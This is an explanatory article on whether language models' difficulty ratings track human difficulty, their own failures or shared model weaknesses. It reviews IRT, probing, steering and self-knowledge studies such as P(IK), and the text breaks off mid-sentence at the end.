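# Whether language models rate task difficulty by their own failures or by human standards

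## How human difficulty, model difficulty and a model's rating differ

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rate how hard a task is by giving a score out of ten, a label such as "medium", or a choice of the harder of two tasks. Test designers would like to use these ratings to estimate the difficulty of exam questions before any student has answered them, and engineers would like to use them to decide which questions to pass on to a slower and more expensive model. Both uses depend on whether the rating describes difficulty for people or for the model. A model's training text contains a great deal about what people find hard, but the model's own strengths and weaknesses may not match theirs.

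In Problem 4 of the first 2025 paper of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, contestants must count the pairs of whole numbers x and y, each between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, a total of 118, but this counts (0, 0) twice, so the right answer is 117. The blogger lemmata (2025), in *ai did well on the 2025 aime*, reports that people make this double-counting mistake (posters in a forum thread mourned the "118 gang") while the AI models solve the problem perfectly. lemmata gives no figure for how many contestants missed it, so "hard for people" means here only that people make this mistake.

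Suppose someone asks one of those models to rate the problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. A 2 would fairly describe the model's own record, while a 5 might fairly describe the contestants' record. The model could also answer 2 because language models in general do not make this slip. Since the model's own record and the record of models in general both fit a rating of 2 on this problem, the rating alone would not show which of them it reflected.

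### Difficulty for people

Human difficulty is how often people in a stated population fail a task. In the University of Georgia's high school mathematics tournament (UGA, 2024), 47.9% of students failed the first problem of the speed round and 97.8% failed the sixth. A failure rate doesn't show how people fail. In the multiple-choice round, problems 5 and 11 had similar failure rates, 72.2% and 71.5%, but 163 students answered problem 5 wrongly and 66 left it blank, while 58 answered problem 11 wrongly and 168 left it blank. Problem 5 looks like an AIME-style trap, and problem 11 like something most students could not start.

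The share also depends on who sat the test. Students at a mathematics tournament are not a sample of all teenagers, and a problem that half of them solve might defeat nearly everyone in an ordinary classroom. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the task from the people who took it: it estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, abilities and difficulties lie on one common scale, and

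P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A student of ability 1 who faces a task of difficulty 0 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, of solving it. If the difficulty rises to 2, the chance drops to 0.27, and when ability equals difficulty, it is one half. In practice, a program starts from the table of answers and searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a difficulty of 1.3 can be interpreted only if one knows the scale.

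Comparing human difficulty with a model's failures requires tasks that both people and models have attempted. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains six sets of tasks and gives every task a difficulty score between 0 and 1. The scores come from people for three of the sets, which contain 3,975 competition mathematics problems, 7,663 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, and 76,763 chess puzzles from Lichess. The mathematics scores come from an item response theory (IRT) model. A question about two people frosting cupcakes gets 0.134, and one about how many distinct integers can fill a 16 × 16 table under certain limits gets 0.784. The programming and chess scores come from Glicko-2, a rating system from competitive chess that can treat each attempt as a game between the person and the problem.

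The difficulty scores for the other three sets, GSM8K (school word problems), ARC (science questions) and Winogrande (common-sense puzzles), come from language models' results on a public leaderboard. Ding and colleagues searched for the subset of models whose average accuracy ranked the problems most nearly as human volunteers had. The volunteers had judged which of two problems was harder, so their rankings reflect opinion rather than how often people fail. Because this selection builds some agreement with human opinion into the scores, they are neither a measure of human difficulty nor a clean measure of what models find hard. A model's rating could correlate with them because it tracks model failures or because it tracks human opinion.

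Even the mathematics scores need some care. On the AMC papers, which make up part of that set, students choose among five options. Ding and colleagues removed the options, so that a model has to produce the answer itself. Their formula for the students does allow for lucky guesses:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))),

where c is the chance of hitting the right option blindly. With c = 0.2, the student who had a 0.73 chance above now has 0.78. Still, the human score and the model's failures on "the same" problem come from two slightly different tasks, and options help most on exactly the problems where one can work backwards from them.

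### Difficulty for models

Own difficulty is how often the rating model itself fails a task. Measuring it takes several attempts, because a model's output is partly random and it may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) have a model answer each question K times and take the share of correct answers as its success rate. Own difficulty is one minus that rate. They collected 50 answers per question from small models but only 5 from GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, because of the expense.

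A model's failure rate depends on the conditions under which it is measured. GPT-OSS-20B has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave it the same mathematics questions at different settings and counted the most common of five answers as its answer. It failed 13.4% of the questions at the low setting and 8.0% at the high one. A rating that was accurate for the low setting would overstate the difficulty at the high one.

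How difficult a problem appears for a model can depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries fails 99% of the time, yet its chance of at least one success in 500 independent tries is above 99%. Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, take this gap as evidence of ability that a single answer does not show. They add that results also depend on how the attempts are combined. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, leading models scored between 31.6% and 38.1% when the best of 32 attempts was selected, while a procedure that had a model check and revise its drafts solved five of the six problems.

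How easy a problem seems for a model depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports that Mathstral-7B, a small mathematics model, reached the right final answer at least once in 4,096 attempts on 68 of 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. That hardly makes those problems easy for it, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program that guessed at random would hit the right one within 4,096 tries about 98% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that a model can reach a correct answer by wrong reasoning. For most purposes, it makes sense to define a model's own difficulty as its failure rate on one attempt, at the settings people will actually use, since a person who relies on the model usually gets one answer.

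Shared model difficulty is how often other language models fail the task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured something close to it in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* by treating 21 models as a class of students and fitting the Rasch model to their answers. Models that learn from similar text tend to fail on similar things, so shared difficulty can be hard to tell apart from the difficulty a single model has.

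A difficulty rating differs from all of these because it is a judgement, not a record of results. *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) classifies measures of difficulty by whether people or language models produce them, and by whether they rest on performance or judgement. One of the resulting categories is human judgement, which includes the labels that teachers and contest organisers attach to problems. These labels record what people think is hard, which can differ from how often people fail. The AIME problem above, for example, looks routine, but people still get it wrong. If a model takes its standards from human writing, it may well have learned the labels rather than the failure rates.

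Studies also differ in how they ask for ratings. Ballon and colleagues repeatedly have a model pick the harder of two problems, then turn its choices into scores with a formula of the same form as Rasch's, except that it compares two problems instead of a person and a problem. Li and colleagues show the model the correct answer, then ask it to estimate the difficulty directly. Seeing the answer first may make it harder for the model to notice that it would have gotten the problem wrong.

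### Measuring agreement

Five tasks are enough to show how researchers compare these quantities. The figures are invented.

| Task | People who fail | Model's rating | Model's own attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2 | solved |
| B | 30% | 1 | solved |
| C | 50% | 5 | failed |
| D | 70% | 6 | solved |
| E | 90% | 9 | failed |

Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The tasks rank A, B, C, D, E by human failures and B, A, C, D, E by the model's rating. A and B are each one rank out of place, so the squared differences sum to 2, and the usual formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. Because only the order counts, the correlation would still be 0.9 if the model had rated all five tasks between 3.0 and 3.4 in the same order, even though such ratings would be nearly useless for judging how much harder E is than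 A.

AUROC suits cases where the outcome is either right or wrong. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed task had a higher rating than a randomly chosen solved one. Guessing would give 0.5. The model failed C and E and solved A, B and D, which makes six pairs of one failed and one solved task. The failed task has the higher rating in every pair except C and D, where the model rated D higher, at 6, but solved it. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

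Some studies look for information about difficulty in a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a question, instead of asking the model for a rating. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Lugoloobi and colleagues use the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. They fit the weights on one set of questions so that the sum comes as close as possible to a known quantity, such as a human difficulty score or the model's success rate, and then test the probe on other questions. They also train the same kind of predictor on only the question's length and vocabulary, to check whether the activations add anything beyond these surface features. A successful probe shows that information about difficulty is present in the activations and easy to extract, but not that the model uses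 it when giving a rating.

### Why a rating can predict failures it knows nothing about

The model's ratings predict its own failures with an AUROC of 0.83, but this does not show self-knowledge, because a model that merely repeated what people find hard would do just as well. The share of people who fail each task, in the table's first column of numbers, also has an AUROC of 0.83. Like the model's ratings, it is higher for the failed task (C or E) than for the solved task in five of the six pairs.

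The main problem in inferring whether a rating follows human difficulty or model difficulty is that the two are correlated. Ding and colleagues ran six leading models of early 2024 on their tasks and found that accuracy generally fell as the difficulty score rose. Li and colleagues compared difficulty scores for students with those for 21 models and found weaker but still positive correlations, from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on the mathematics section of the SAT. Any rating that follows human standards will therefore also partly track the model's failures.

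What one wants to know is whether the rating still follows the model's failures among tasks that are equally hard for people. Partial correlation gives an estimate. Write R for the rating, M for the model's own difficulty and H for human difficulty, and r_RM for the correlation between rating and own difficulty, and so on. Then

r(RM.H) = (r_RM − r_RH × r_MH) / √((1 − r_RH²)(1 − r_MH²)).

The product r_RH × r_MH is the correlation we would expect between a model's rating of a task and the task's difficulty for that model if human difficulty were the only link between them. The formula subtracts this product from the observed correlation and rescales the result.

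Suppose a model's rating correlates 0.8 with human difficulty and 0.4 with the model's own difficulty, and the two difficulties correlate 0.5 with each other. The rating's link to human difficulty accounts for its entire correlation with the model's own difficulty, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The partial correlation between the rating and the model's own difficulty, controlling for human difficulty, is therefore 0, and the rating is purely human-referenced. A researcher who looked only at the 0.4 correlation would wrongly report that the model has some insight into its own failures.

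In the second case the rating correlates 0.5 with human difficulty and 0.7 with model difficulty, and the two difficulties again correlate 0.5. The product is now 0.25, the numerator is 0.45, the denominator is 0.75, and the partial correlation is 0.6. This rating is largely self-referential. Exchanging M and H in the formula measures how well the rating follows human difficulty among tasks that the model fails equally often. The result is about 0.76 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, so even the second rating slightly follows human standards.

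The formula assumes roughly linear relations and controls only for the variables included in it. Holding human difficulty fixed does not control for difficulty shared across models, so the 0.6 in the second case could arise because the model's ratings reflect the weaknesses of language models in general and it happens to have the usual ones. In principle, one can hold shared model difficulty fixed too, but that requires results from many other models on the same tasks.

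### Ceilings and small samples

Model difficulty can only correlate with another measure if it varies between tasks, and it varies little when a model solves nearly all of them. This is called a ceiling effect. In the study by Li and colleagues, more than 90% of the models solved 75.6% of the medical licensing questions, and 70.4% of the third that medical students found hardest. Model difficulty therefore hardly varies across most of the exam, which leaves little for a rating to track and partly explains the low correlation of 0.13 between human and model difficulty.

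The best models now also make few errors on the AIME. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) puts the score of the top 1% of human participants at 84.4%. In *MathArena* (2025), which compares models on recent competitions, OpenAI's o3 scored 95.83% on the AIME, give or take 3.6 points, and the margins are wide enough that at least nine models could each rank first. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, 95.83% means five wrong answers out of 120, so o3 never failed on at least 25 of the problems. If the five wrong answers fell on five different problems, an AUROC for the model's ratings would compare those five with the other 25. Ratings unrelated to the failures would still give a value between roughly 0.22 and 0.78 about 95% of the time, so a result of 0.7 would not be good evidence that the ratings track the failures.

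Using few attempts per task causes a similar problem. A model that fails a problem one time in ten will get through five attempts without a failure 59% of the time, which makes that problem look the same as one it never fails. Suppose that a model's true failure rates average 30% across tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that its ratings correlate 0.6 with those rates. A researcher should expect to measure a correlation of about 0.26 with one attempt per task, 0.44 with five and 0.58 with fifty. Studies that use fewer attempts for their larger models, as Lugoloobi and colleagues had to, will therefore tend to find weaker links in those models for reasons unrelated to the information those models carry about themselves.

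Errors in measuring model difficulty and human difficulty affect the partial correlation differently. If the model's own difficulty is noisy, r_RM and r_MH shrink by the same factor, so a partial correlation of 0 stays at 0 and a nonzero one looks smaller. With five attempts per task and the same assumptions, the 0.6 in the second case above would come out near 0.41. Noise in *human* difficulty is more misleading, because controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the effect of human difficulty on the rating. If a fifth of the variance in the human scores is error, the purely human-referenced rating in the first case has a partial correlation of about 0.13 with the model's own failures and looks slightly self-referential. A weak positive result may therefore mean only that the human scores come from the wrong population, or from a version of the task with answer options that the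 model never saw.

There are three views about what a model's difficulty rating reflects. If it reflects human ideas of what is hard, it should follow human difficulty whether or not the model itself fails. If it reflects the model's own chances of failure, it should separate the tasks the model fails from those it solves, even when people find them equally hard. If it reflects what language models in general get wrong, one model's ratings should predict another model's failures about as well as they predict its own.

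## The view that models repeat human ideas of what is hard

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, and people often write about how hard things are. Textbooks label exercises by grade level or as "challenging", contests number their problems roughly from easiest to hardest, and students complain on forums about problems they couldn't solve. The same text contains almost nothing about the model's own failures in training, because they hadn't happened when people wrote it. On this view, a model asked to rate a task's difficulty can draw on the many human judgments it has learned, but has no comparable record of its own failures.

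### How training text could produce a human answer

Public information about difficulty can be plentiful, as it is in competition mathematics. Ding and colleagues point out that the organisers of the AMC and AIME publish the share of students who solved each problem. The website Art of Problem Solving also rates contests for difficulty from 1 to 10. It gives an early AMC 10 problem a 1 or 2, and a problem from the February round of HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, about 6. So when someone asks a model to rate a contest problem out of ten, a scale for doing so already exists online.

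During training, the model must predict the text that follows a problem, including remarks about how hard it was. It will predict those remarks better if its activations represent the features that usually go with them, such as the topic, the notation or the number of conditions. The model must also predict problems from remarks about difficulty, and a heading like "Very Hard AIME Problems" makes some kinds of question more likely than others. Neither prediction requires the model to solve anything. When a user later asks how hard a problem is, the most likely continuation is the kind of answer a person would write.

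A model's own failures do shape it later, during reinforcement learning, when it attempts problems and receives a reward for correct final answers. This reward changes how the model solves problems, but the model gets no practice in describing its record of successes and failures unless someone also rewards accurate ratings.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that a model needs a written record of its own failures to rate difficulty by them. A model's activations may carry some trace of uncertainty while it processes a question, and its rating could draw on that trace even if no text ever described it. Learning from human text therefore makes human standards the likely default, but it doesn't rule out ratings based on the model's own failures. If information about difficulty comes from human text that all models share, models of very different ability should carry much the same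 information, even though they fail on different tasks.

### Probes on sixty models

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tested whether linear probes could recover difficulty labels from the activations of 60 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used three sets from Easy2Hard-Bench: AMC and Codeforces, which have human labels, and GSM8K, which has labels from language models. They sampled 500 problems from each of the two mathematics sets.

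Lugoloobi and Russell prompted the models to solve the problems without asking for a rating. A chat prompt ends with a few fixed markers that signal the start of the model's turn. Lugoloobi and Russell recorded the activations at each marker in every layer. They trained a separate probe for each marker and layer on four fifths of the problems, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested on every problem. A model's score is the average Spearman correlation of its best probe. Picking the best of many probes inflates the score slightly. With 500 problems, however, chance variation is only about 0.01 at a correlation of 0.88 and 0.03 at 0.58, so the selection cannot explain large gaps between the sets.

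| Model | AMC (human labels) | Codeforces (human labels) | GSM8K (labels from models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.884 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, before instruction tuning | 0.868 | 0.649 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.839 | 0.571 | 0.429 |

The best scores were 0.88 for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models robustly encode what people find hard, but are poor at predicting what is hard for other language models.

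The AMC column fits well with the idea that models learn what humans find hard from their training text. The smallest model in the table has less than a hundredth of the largest model's parameters and must fail far more of these problems, yet human difficulty is almost as easy to recover from it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also scored nearly as well before it was trained to follow instructions as it did afterwards, so the information seems to come from learning to predict text.

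The Codeforces result fits this view less well, because the Llama score rose from 0.65 to 0.81 with instruction tuning. Either the later training added something, or the untuned model handled the chat format badly.

Lugoloobi and Russell also measured how the scores change with size by fitting

1 − ρ = C × N^(−α),

where ρ is the probe's correlation, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.045 for AMC, which means that a model ten times larger closes about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. For Codeforces, with α at 0.066, it closes about 14%, and for GSM8K, at 0.020, less than 5%. The trend for GSM8K is also very loose, since size accounts for only 12% of the variation between models (on a logarithmic scale), against 40% for AMC.

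### Why the gap between AMC and GSM8K proves little

The GSM8K labels describe the failures of the leaderboard models, so the drop from 0.88 to 0.58 does not prove that models encode human difficulty and little else. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B predicted other models' errors poorly, but Llama's activations may still contain information about its own. Testing this would require a probe trained on Llama's own success rate, like those that Lugoloobi and colleagues later trained for other models on AMC problems.

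The GSM8K labels are not even clearly distinct from human ones. Ding and colleagues had selected the leaderboard models for their agreement with volunteers, and the labels matched the majority of five people on 94% of the pairs compared. That figure overstates the agreement, because the selection partly guarantees it and the count leaves out pairs with similar scores. Still, labels that agree with people this often can hardly measure model difficulty as opposed to human difficulty. The 0.58 could equally reflect a poorer recovery of human opinion on a set of easy problems.

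The sets also differ in how widely their problems range. The AMC set runs from middle-school contests to problems near olympiad level, while GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic. Ranking an olympiad problem above a sum about cupcakes is easy, and ranking two sums about cupcakes is not. The usual formula for this effect is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where r is the correlation on the wide set, r′ is the correlation on the narrow set, and u is the narrow set's spread of true difficulty as a fraction of the wide set's. With r = 0.88 and u = 0.38, r′ comes out at 0.58. In other words, if GSM8K covered a bit under two fifths of the spread, an equally accurate probe would show the whole drop. Nobody can read the actual fraction off the labels, because Ding and colleagues put each set on its own scale from 0 to 1.

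Noise in the labels probably adds to the gap. Ding and colleagues' two GSM8K examples have scores of 0.190 ± 0.111 and 0.759 ± 0.295, while the margins on their four contest examples range from 0.018 to 0.085. Lugoloobi and Russell also mention noise as one possible explanation.

A fairer comparison would use both kinds of label on the same problems, and the labels differ enough to make this worthwhile. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, fitted a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models. The resulting difficulty scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with human-based ratings on Codeforces problems and 0.42 with the five difficulty levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

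### What happened during reinforcement learning

Because a model's own failures shape it during reinforcement learning, studying this stage can show whether the model replaces human ideas of difficulty with something else. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 8,890 MATH problems of level 3 or above. Its accuracy on 500 separate MATH problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. They saved a copy of the model at every step and trained new probes on each copy.

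The AMC labels stayed about as easy to recover or became easier. The GSM8K labels became harder to recover across the early and middle layers, with correlations falling by up to half. After Lugoloobi and Russell removed the overall training trend from both the probe scores and the accuracy, copies with better AMC probes still tended to be more accurate (p < 0.001), and copies with better GSM8K probes tended to be less accurate (p = 0.022).

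They infer that reinforcement learning amplifies the human signal. This reading most favours the view that models keep to human standards, because the human signal survived training that depended on the model's own successes and failures. But the training may instead have made the model's activations more informative about contest problems in general. The training problems were hard contest mathematics, like the AMC set, which shares some problems with MATH, and the model got no such practice on grade-school word problems.

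The decline for GSM8K would also be expected if Qwen had perfect information about its own failures. The GSM8K labels reflect the leaderboard models' record, which stayed fixed, so an accurate measure of difficulty for Qwen would have drifted away from them as Qwen improved. Only a probe trained on Qwen's own success rate at each step could have shown whether Qwen was gaining or losing information about its failures. All of this evidence comes from one training run, in which neighbouring copies of the model closely resemble each other, so the p-values overstate its strength.

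### How much a probe can get from wording and topic

Even the result for human labels is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because hard contest problems use different words from easy ones. A predictor that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on vocabulary alone reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with the AMC labels, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for linear probes on the models they tested. Question length had a correlation of only 0.15.

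The AMC labels also contain a good deal of human opinion. Solve rates from different contests are not comparable, because stronger students sit the harder contests. Ding and colleagues therefore used contest ratings from Art of Problem Solving to put the problems on one scale. A probe that only identified which contest a problem came from would recover part of that scale, with no information about how students did on the problem itself.

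This is consistent with the view that models repeat human ideas, since a person who repeats received ideas about difficulty also relies on such cues. But it narrows what models can be said to repeat. The activations may contain little more than the fact that problems of this kind appear in hard contests, which doesn't show where students go wrong.

The cues are at least not tied to English words. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, a 2026 study of the AMC problems in several languages, found a difficulty signal that the languages had in common. (*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers only mathematics, and a problem's topic would of course survive translation.)

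Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found a similar direction for the difficulty levels in DeepMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems whose labels they describe as human annotations. The probe's predictions correlated with these labels at 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The labels are assigned levels rather than solve rates, so at best they measure judgements of difficulty. DeepMath appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, so those models are unlikely to have memorised the labels, although their training data may well have included the problems or discussions of them.

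Lee and colleagues then controlled for topic, prompt length, and the entropy of the model's first word, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words. The correlations fell to 0.10, 0.43 and 0.29. If controlling for topic caused the drop, the probe had mostly learned that some branches of mathematics count as harder than others, which would fit the training-text view. If controlling for entropy caused it, the probe had partly been picking up the model's own uncertainty. This is plausible for Qwen, since entropy alone correlated 0.60 with the labels, but Lee and colleagues report only the result of applying all three controls together.

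The probes also generalized poorly. Applied without retraining to 500 MATH problems, they ranked the five official levels with correlations of 0.47, 0.25 and 0.41. The lowest was for the DeepSeek-based model, which had scored best on DeepMath. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, found a similar problem with ModernBERT, a small text model that classifies passages instead of writing answers. They trained it to predict expert difficulty levels from a problem and a human-written solution. Within a benchmark, it picked the exact level 42% to 57% of the time and came within one level about 90% of the time. On a second benchmark, whose labels follow the same expert scale, exact accuracy dropped to between 29% and 37%. So a program can learn roughly how hard a text looks without solving the problem, but much of what it learns seems to be specific to the dataset it was trained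 on.

### Solution length and token probabilities

A model that did not repeat human standards might judge difficulty by its own effort or uncertainty. Helzerman and colleagues tested how closely measures of effort and uncertainty follow human difficulty labels. They gave six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,000 problems from each of two contest benchmarks, HARP and Omni-MATH. For each solution, they recorded the number of tokens (words and word fragments) and the probability the model had given each one.

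The better of these measures correlated about 0.35 to 0.40 with the expert levels. Solutions to harder problems were longer, and their least probable token had a lower probability. On HARP, length alone explained 17.5% of the variance in expert level, more than the 13.5% explained by whether the answer was correct, but on Omni-MATH length explained only 6.4%. Human-written solutions are also longer for harder problems, so the link between length and difficulty may come partly from models imitating people.

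Helzerman and colleagues then studied 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates, and compared the expert difficulty levels with contestants' actual scores. Human scores correlated with the levels at an absolute value of 0.80, while solution length and token probabilities correlated with them at less than 0.10. The models' accuracy stayed flat across the three levels, while people's fell. The narrow range of difficulty cannot fully explain the models' results, because human scores tracked the levels closely over the same range.

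For these six models, then, a rating based on effort or token probabilities would agree poorly with human labels on the hardest problems. If a model's ratings did agree well there, the model probably drew on the wording of the problem or on remembered discussion of it. However, none of the six models was trained for extended reasoning, and the automatic judge that marked the answers agrees with human graders 86% of the time.

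### Whether a model uses what a probe can find

Steering is one way to check whether a model uses the information a probe recovers. It means changing the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs and observing the effect on the output.

Lugoloobi and Russell treated the weights of their AMC probe as a direction from easy to hard. They added multiples of it, from −3 to 3, to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as it solved MATH problems. Pushing towards "easy" raised accuracy, shortened the answers and led the model to write more Python code. Pushing towards "hard" made answers longer and mostly lowered accuracy, though a multiple of +1 raised it on hard problems.

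In Lugoloobi and Russell's main example, the model has to find every n for which there are positive numbers a₁ to aₙ whose sum is 96, whose squares sum to 144 and whose cubes sum to 216. Since 144² equals 96 × 216, equality holds in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so every number is 1.5 and n is 64. Without steering, the model printed the fragment "legitim" over and over. Steered at −3, it wrote some code and reached 64. The improvement came from breaking a loop, which steering in an unrelated direction might also have done. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with random directions. They also steered only one model and never asked it for a rating.

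Lee and colleagues did include random controls, with mixed results. They intervened on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They picked four heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that lowered the probe's estimate and four that raised it, then strengthened one group and weakened the other. On level 3 problems, this raised the estimate from 2.7 to 3.8 or lowered it to 1.6, depending on which group they strengthened. These shifts were close to guaranteed because they had chosen the heads for their effect on the probe.

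Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test with a second probe, trained on separate problems. Adjusting the chosen heads towards "easy" lowered the probe's difficulty estimate for Qwen by 0.14, but adjusting random heads lowered it by 0.37. The results for the DeepSeek-based model were closer to what was predicted, as the estimate fell by 0.65 with the chosen heads and by 0.07 with random ones. When that model was pushed towards "hard", though, adjusting the chosen heads raised the estimate by 0.38, while adjusting other heads of similar strength raised it by 0.83. The effect on Qwen's answers is also hard to interpret, because pushing the heads in either direction shortened them. Pushing towards "hard" shortened answers to level 3 problems from 809 tokens to 692, and in the later test pushing towards "easy" shortened answers by 108 tokens on average.

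Gjølbye and colleagues give another reason not to equate what a probe can recover with what a model uses. They tracked activations through the whole solution and measured how direct their path was from start to finish, after correcting for length. On programming problems, harder tasks went with more direct paths in models trained for reasoning (a median correlation of 0.41) but not in their ordinary counterparts (−0.04). Probes on the prompt showed no matching difference between the two kinds of model. How easily a probe can decode difficulty before a model starts answering is therefore a poor guide to how much difficulty affects the solution.

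A model's stated difficulty rating may not match what its activations represent. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a probe that could recover the direction of cause and effect from a model's activations, even though the model's yes-or-no answers failed to express it. Lugoloobi and Russell believe that models similarly represent human difficulty well but "struggle to articulate it explicitly". If so, this somewhat weakens the view that models repeat human ideas of what is hard. That view is about what models say, and a model that simply repeated the human answer should rate difficulty about as well as the probe predicts it.

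Their evidence for this failure is thin, however. They cite Ding and colleagues, who had GPT-4-Turbo score problems from 1 to 10 and found that it agreed with the benchmark's labels on 62% of pairs of science questions and 60% of pairs of common-sense puzzles, where guessing would give 50%. But those labels come from leaderboard models, so poor agreement with them does little to show that GPT-4-Turbo cannot state what people find hard. Ding and colleagues report in their appendix that its rankings were similar to those of the volunteers, but in their list of limitations they call it an unreliable proxy for them.

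The ratings themselves are the better evidence, but they can fail to track a model's own failures without following human standards. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that on a graduate economics exam, models rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings otherwise barely tracked their own success. To connect such ratings to the probes, one could ask a model how hard a problem is while shifting its activations along the human-difficulty direction, then compare the result with equally large shifts in random directions. If the model bases its rating on the human-difficulty signal, the rating should move with shifts along that direction and stay roughly the same under random ones.

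## The view that models register their own chances of failure

A model can carry information about its failures without having a written record of them. If someone asks for the birth year of Thabo Mbeki, a former president of South Africa, the model's activations may differ depending on whether training left that year recoverable from its parameters, even before it writes a word. On this view, such differences exist for many kinds of task, and the model can use them when it rates difficulty.

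### Training models to predict what they know

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether language models of up to 52 billion parameters could learn to predict if they know the answer to a question. For each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to match these labels. This output, P(IK), is the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, based only on the question and made before it proposes an answer.

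P(IK) separated new trivia questions that the largest model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. The same training carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. Adding arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA questions to the training, but no GSM8K problems, raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752. On unfamiliar tasks the probabilities were often much too low, even where they separated the questions well.

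P(IK) also changed when the model got help, so it is more than a fixed label for each question. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. But a person with the article would find the question easy too, so this result doesn't distinguish the model's own difficulty from human difficulty.

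Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general. To check, they trained P(IK) for two models, A and B, which had the same design and roughly equal ability but learned from different text. They then looked at the questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

| Set of questions | Mean P(IK) for model A | Mean P(IK) for model B |
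|---|---|---|
| The 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

General difficulty cannot explain this crossover, because it would make both models' predictions higher on the same set of questions. But the differences are small, at five to seven percentage points, and they could arise without any inner signal. Each model trained on its own results, so it could have learned which topics it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer with the same results could.

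A second experiment addressed this by also training each model on the other's results. For predicting A's successes, starting the training from A (AUROC 0.8633) or from B (0.8631) made almost no difference. For predicting B's successes, starting from B worked better (0.8717) than starting from A (0.8460). If B learns this sort of task slightly better than A, and each model has the same fixed advantage in predicting its own successes, that advantage is about 0.013. Nearly everything P(IK) learned was therefore available to a different model of similar ability. Kadavath and colleagues call these results "mixed but encouraging", which seems about right.

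Later work has mostly dropped Kadavath and colleagues' method of retraining the whole model. Retraining shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the prediction was already in the model. Users also would not read the extra output. Kadavath and colleagues tried training the model to state its confidence in words, from 0% to 100%, hoping that this would transfer better to new tasks, but they kept the extra output because early experiments showed no major gains.

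### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the models unchanged. They gave trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before any answer. They then averaged the activations for the questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the others, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction from failure to success. The score of a new question with activations h is

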